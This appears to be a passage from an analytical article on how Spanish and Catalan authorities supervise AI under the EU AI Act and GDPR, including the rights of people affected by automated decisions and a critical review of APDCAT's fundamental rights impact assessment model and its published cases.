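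The department must immediately inform the company that provides the system, and then AESIA, the market surveillance authority for benefits. The company must also report to AESIA, no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. AESIA must then inform APDCAT as a fundamental-rights authority. The AI Act does not require the department to tell APDCAT directly, so APDCAT might first hear of the incident from a rejected applicant. The GDPR requires organisations to report personal data breaches within 72 hours where people may be at risk, but a biased score is not such a breach if nobody has lost, altered or disclosed any data.

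AESIA can demand documents from the company and the department, including the data the company used to train the system. Under the AI Act, APDCAT has to ask AESIA for them, and it can also request a test. Under the GDPR, APDCAT can order the department to explain how it used the applicants' data and to provide the records. It can order the company to do the same if the company handles those data on the department's behalf.

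Both authorities can stop the system. AESIA can order the company to correct it or withdraw it from the market, which would also protect people in Madrid or Seville if administrations there had bought it. APDCAT can ban the department from using it to process applicants' data. The effect would be much the same for a family waiting for a decision in Catalonia, but APDCAT's order would not apply to a council in Seville.

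Neither authority can fine the department. AESIA can only warn it and order it to correct the problem, and Spain's data protection law similarly protects public bodies from fines. AESIA can fine the company for breaking the AI Act, and if the company did not report the incident, the maximum fine rises to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. The company also risks a fine under the GDPR if it broke its duties as a processor.

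If the system is one of the older ones exempt from the high-risk rules, its exemption ends on 2 August 2030 because it is meant for a public authority. APDCAT could still use its GDPR powers in the meantime.

The other concerns companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as a chatbot developer might. Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies instead of the national authorities, with exceptions that do not include benefits. The company would report the incident to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based, possibly Ireland. AESIA would still supervise the department, and APDCAT could still order it to stop using the applicants' data.

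## Protecting people from automated decisions

Borràs said in Jersey that the AI Act gives individuals no new rights, which is wrong if taken literally, because Article 86 creates a right to an explanation and Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator. Her conclusion that people will depend on the GDPR and its authorities is more convincing, because the GDPR gives them more ways to challenge a decision.

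### What a person can demand

Suppose a Catalan council uses AI software to decide which families get help with school meals. If the software rejects a family and no employee looks at the case, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, explains that Article 22 is framed as a right but works as a general ban. An organisation can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, has the person's explicit consent, or is authorised by EU or national law.

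If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A council would usually rely on a law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards. The family can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. These are rights against the controller, here the council, and APDCAT can enforce them.

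The protection is much weaker if an employee reads the software's recommendation and signs the decision. Under EU guidelines that Levitina cites, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, so Article 22 still applies if the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. But a family can hardly tell how carefully the employee reviewed its case. Levitina adds that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of human reviewers, who may trust the machine too much or have biases of their own.

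The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might cover a council whose staff almost always follow the software.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision, while the GDPR has no equally explicit right for decisions in which a human takes a real part.

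This right does not cover critical infrastructure, other laws can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the postponed high-risk rules, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. An explanation does not change the decision, so the family would still have to appeal to the council, go to court or find a supervisor willing to act.

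Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the system never affected them. For school meals, that would be AESIA if the Spanish bill passes unchanged. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not oblige it to rule on the family's case. The GDPR gives people stronger rights. They can take APDCAT to court if it ignores their complaint or leaves them without news for three months, and they can also sue the organisation that misused their data and claim compensation.

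Some people get little protection from either law. A private landlord might use an AI program to rank applicants for a flat and then choose among the top three. Article 22 does not apply if the landlord really makes the choice, and Annex III does not list private renting. Rejected applicants can ask to see their data but have no specific right to an explanation.

Individual rights are also a poor way to discover patterns. A family that receives an explanation learns about its own case, but may never find out that the software rejected most of the families on its street. Someone has to examine the whole system, preferably before it affects anyone. Most of Borràs's proposals concern this kind of prevention.

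### ChatGPT and "shadow AI"

At a 2023 event in Barcelona marking five years of the GDPR, Borràs said ChatGPT had recently shown that AI needed regulation. According to APDCAT, she argued that people must be made aware that using AI is not harmless. She also called for more transparency about data processing and its effects, and for data protection by design and by default, which means building safeguards into a system from the start and making the most protective settings the default. She wanted the GDPR to make organisations use data with guarantees, not to stop them from using it.

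In its *Recomanació 1/2023 de l’Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de dades*, dated 21 April 2023, APDCAT advised the bodies it supervises not to use ChatGPT in public functions or services that involved personal data. Italy's data protection authority had blocked the service three weeks earlier. APDCAT was concerned that ChatGPT might be collecting data about children or vulnerable people without a proper legal basis, and that someone could use the data to profile them and make decisions about them. It was also concerned that people would have no practical way to exercise their rights.

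The advice was to last until the EDPB took a position or issued guidance. An EDPB task force reported in May 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* quotes the task force's warning that automatically collecting data from web pages can "carry peculiar risks" for people's rights. The warning is about how companies gather data and does not cover when staff at a Catalan council may use a chatbot.

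Official advice may also have little effect on employees who use AI without telling anyone. In 2025 APDCAT devoted the closing day of a course for data protection officers to "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of AI at work. APDCAT (2025) warned about this practice and quoted Borràs as saying that "we have no time to lose" in training these officers to deal with AI. M. Ascensión Moro of Sant Feliu de Llobregat town council told the same audience that organisations must give their staff clear guidelines.

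Shadow AI undermines most of the protections above. If a social worker pastes a family's file into a chatbot and copies its assessment, the records will show an ordinary human decision, and the family won't know there is anything to ask about. The council won't know about the chatbot either, so it won't have assessed the risks.

### How the Catalan model works

Borràs's most concrete proposal is a method for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Article 27 of the AI Act lists what such an assessment must contain but gives little guidance on how to do it. APDCAT presented its method to the Catalan Parliament on 28 January 2025, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025). Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at that university, led the working group. APDCAT reported that eleven data protection officers from public and private organisations took part. The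 method builds on Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, divide the work into three phases:

1. **Planning and scoping.** The team describes the system, its data and the people it may affect. It identifies the rights at stake, the controls already in place and the people it should consult. If there is clearly no risk, it can stop here.
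2. **Risk analysis.** The team rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right.
3. **Risk management.** The team chooses measures to prevent or reduce the harm, puts them into effect, rates the remaining risk and monitors the system.

All ratings use four levels: low, medium, high and very high. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four levels partly because assessors are then less likely to settle on the middle of the scale. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the relevant group that the harm could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Effort is low if people lose a little time correcting information, and very high if they cannot overcome the harm, as with a death. A grid combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating for each right.

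The model has no total score for a system because the law protects each right separately, so a low impact on data protection cannot make up for a high impact on freedom of expression. A competing interest may still justify limiting a right, but the team weighs that interest only after rating the impact. The team repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable, and again if the technology or its use changes.

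### A cancer-imaging system

One of the four published cases is an AI system that uses medical images to predict how cancer patients will respond to treatment. The developers planned to train it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and then test it in Asia, Africa and South America. These are the team's overall ratings:

| Right | Risk before | Main measure | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
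| Data protection | Medium | Publish how the original data were obtained and processed | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Very high | Add training data from under-represented groups | Medium |
| Health: European patients, where follow-up can correct an error | High | Tell doctors about the tool's limits and likely errors | Medium |
| Health: all other situations | Very high | The same | High |

The team thought discrimination was highly probable outside Europe, because ethnic differences can affect medical images. It rated exposure as very high because any error could affect everyone in the group concerned, and gravity as very high because patients might get worse cancer treatment. It rated effort as high because the developers would have to adapt or retrain the algorithm. The team expected broader training data to reduce probability and effort to low, which brought the overall risk down to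 medium.

The lower rating is a forecast, and the case reports no tests of a retrained system. The rating for effort is also questionable, because the scale measures how hard it is to overcome the harm, but the team rated how hard it would be to fix the algorithm. Retraining helps later patients but does nothing for a patient who has already had the wrong treatment. If the effort rating had stayed very high for such patients, the severity rating would have too, however good the new data were.

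Even after the measures, the risk to health stayed high in three of the four situations the team considered. The published case leaves open whether that is acceptable. Mantelero and colleagues present their cases as honest attempts, not as models of best practice, and they deserve credit for publishing one with such an awkward result.

The team points out that data protection officers can be expected to know about data protection and privacy, but not necessarily about other fundamental rights. This is also a problem for Borràs, whose case for data protection authorities rests partly on their experience of assessing risks to those rights. An authority can hire or consult other experts, but the FRIA requires knowledge that data protection work alone does not provide.

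### Borràs's three examples

In an interview with Ara in November 2025, Borràs explained the model with three examples, the first of which was the cancer system. The newspaper reports that the system relied only on information from white patients, but the published case refers to data from European health centres, whose patients are not all white. Borràs said the problem had led to expanding the study to other continents. In the published case, the project already included tests outside Europe, and the assessment added the recommendation to broaden the training data.

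Her second example was AI that helps decide who gets a loan or financial aid. It might score people lower for living in a poor neighbourhood where more borrowers fail to repay. Borràs said it should consider the person's own circumstances instead. A lender could reply that every statistical model judges people partly by what similar people have done, and that including neighbourhood may make the predictions more accurate. Her objection is still a good one for public aid, which is meant to help people in need, and where an address may also act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

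This example is not among the four published cases, although Mantelero and colleagues briefly mention credit scoring and benefits. Private lending is normally outside APDCAT's remit, but the authority could act if a Catalan public body used the same method to award aid.

Her third example does come from the published cases. A university platform predicted which students might drop out and showed the result in green, yellow or red. Borràs said that "a psychological bias arose" in practice, discouraging both students and teachers and affecting the right to education. The published case instead describes a risk that the team dealt with at the design stage. The team hid the colours from students to spare them stress, limited teachers to combined results for their classes, and let only tutors see individual predictions. It also concluded that the system did not affect the right to education, because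 the system did not restrict access to education.

The team's reasoning seems too narrow, since a student who gives up because of a red light has lost something even if the university never barred them. Borràs's broader reading is more convincing, but she makes a foreseen danger sound like harm that had already happened. The design changes are good evidence that an assessment can alter a system. The ratings changed less, with the risk to human dignity falling from medium to low and the risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination staying at medium.

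### Who must do an assessment, and who checks it

Article 27 is much narrower than Ara's introduction, which says that "all systems" will need an evaluation. It applies to public bodies and private organisations providing public services when they deploy high-risk systems from Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A town council that uses AI to sort job applications must therefore do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket chain using the same program need not.

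The duty in Article 27 falls on deployers, although APDCAT has described it as one for developers. Developers must manage risks to fundamental rights under other parts of the Act, and they can use the Catalan model to do so. The scope of Article 27 largely matches APDCAT's own remit.

The results, however, go to the market surveillance authority, which under the Spanish bill would usually be AESIA. APDCAT would therefore have to ask for assessments made using its own model. The Act also does not require a deployer to wait for approval before it starts using the system.

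That puts a lot of trust in the organisation's own judgement. In another published case, a company assessed a tool that ranks its employees by their suitability for vacancies. The human resources department had both developed and used the tool. The company rated the overall risk to every right as low, largely because of controls it already had, and stated that it had checked the tool for bias. The rating may be fair, but the published case contains no test results that would let an outsider confirm it.

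Mantelero and colleagues suggest that if deployers neglect the FRIA, or the responsible authority does not enforce it, data protection authorities could use Article 35 of the GDPR to demand a proper analysis wherever personal data are involved. Article 35 already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This argument supports Borràs's case more than the claim about missing rights does, because APDCAT can use that power now. Mantelero and colleagues admit, though, that organisations often do the rights part of these assessments badly.

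Older AI systems may go without a fundamental rights impact assessment for years. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer organisation, treats RisCanvi as an example of algorithmic harm. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. If it counts as a high-risk AI system and its design does not change significantly, the exemption for existing systems could delay an assessment until August 2030.

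The time an assessment takes should not be a great obstacle. Mantelero and colleagues found that people with the right background could complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. But their participants also had help from an expert and a discussion with the whole working group, which a small town council may not have. Organisations may also treat the assessment as paperwork. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing it to a checklist. The Catalan model tries to avoid this by making teams explain their ratings.

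### Adoption and independent evidence

Borràs told Ara that some countries had adopted the model "as their own", and the newspaper named the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil. The evidence varies a good deal:

- **Croatia:** the data protection authority has published the whole guide in Croatian. This is the clearest case.
- **The Basque Country:** its authority signed an agreement with APDCAT to share cases and support training and publicity. According to APDCAT, the two "may agree" to work together on applying the model.
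- **Brazil:** APDCAT has listed it as an adopter, but the event that APDCAT describes there was a presentation to a network of Ibero-American authorities.
- **Malta:** Ara names it without saying who adopted the model or how.

Borràs was more cautious in APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), which she submitted a few months before the interview. It lists only the Croatian and Basque authorities as adopters outside Catalonia, though others may have joined later. It also lists the Catalan government, whose adoption could matter more in practice because its departments will have to carry out FRIAs themselves, whereas a data protection authority that adopts the model is recommending a method that others can ignore.

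Most of the praise for the model comes from APDCAT and the people who developed it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Simón Castellano, 2025), an outside study, compares it with Dutch and Italian methods. It lists technical capacity, supervision and public participation as difficulties for public bodies, and calls for a standard method and more resources. A comparison of methods cannot show whether people receive fairer decisions, which would require following up on systems in use. No independent study of that kind seems to exist for the Catalan model.
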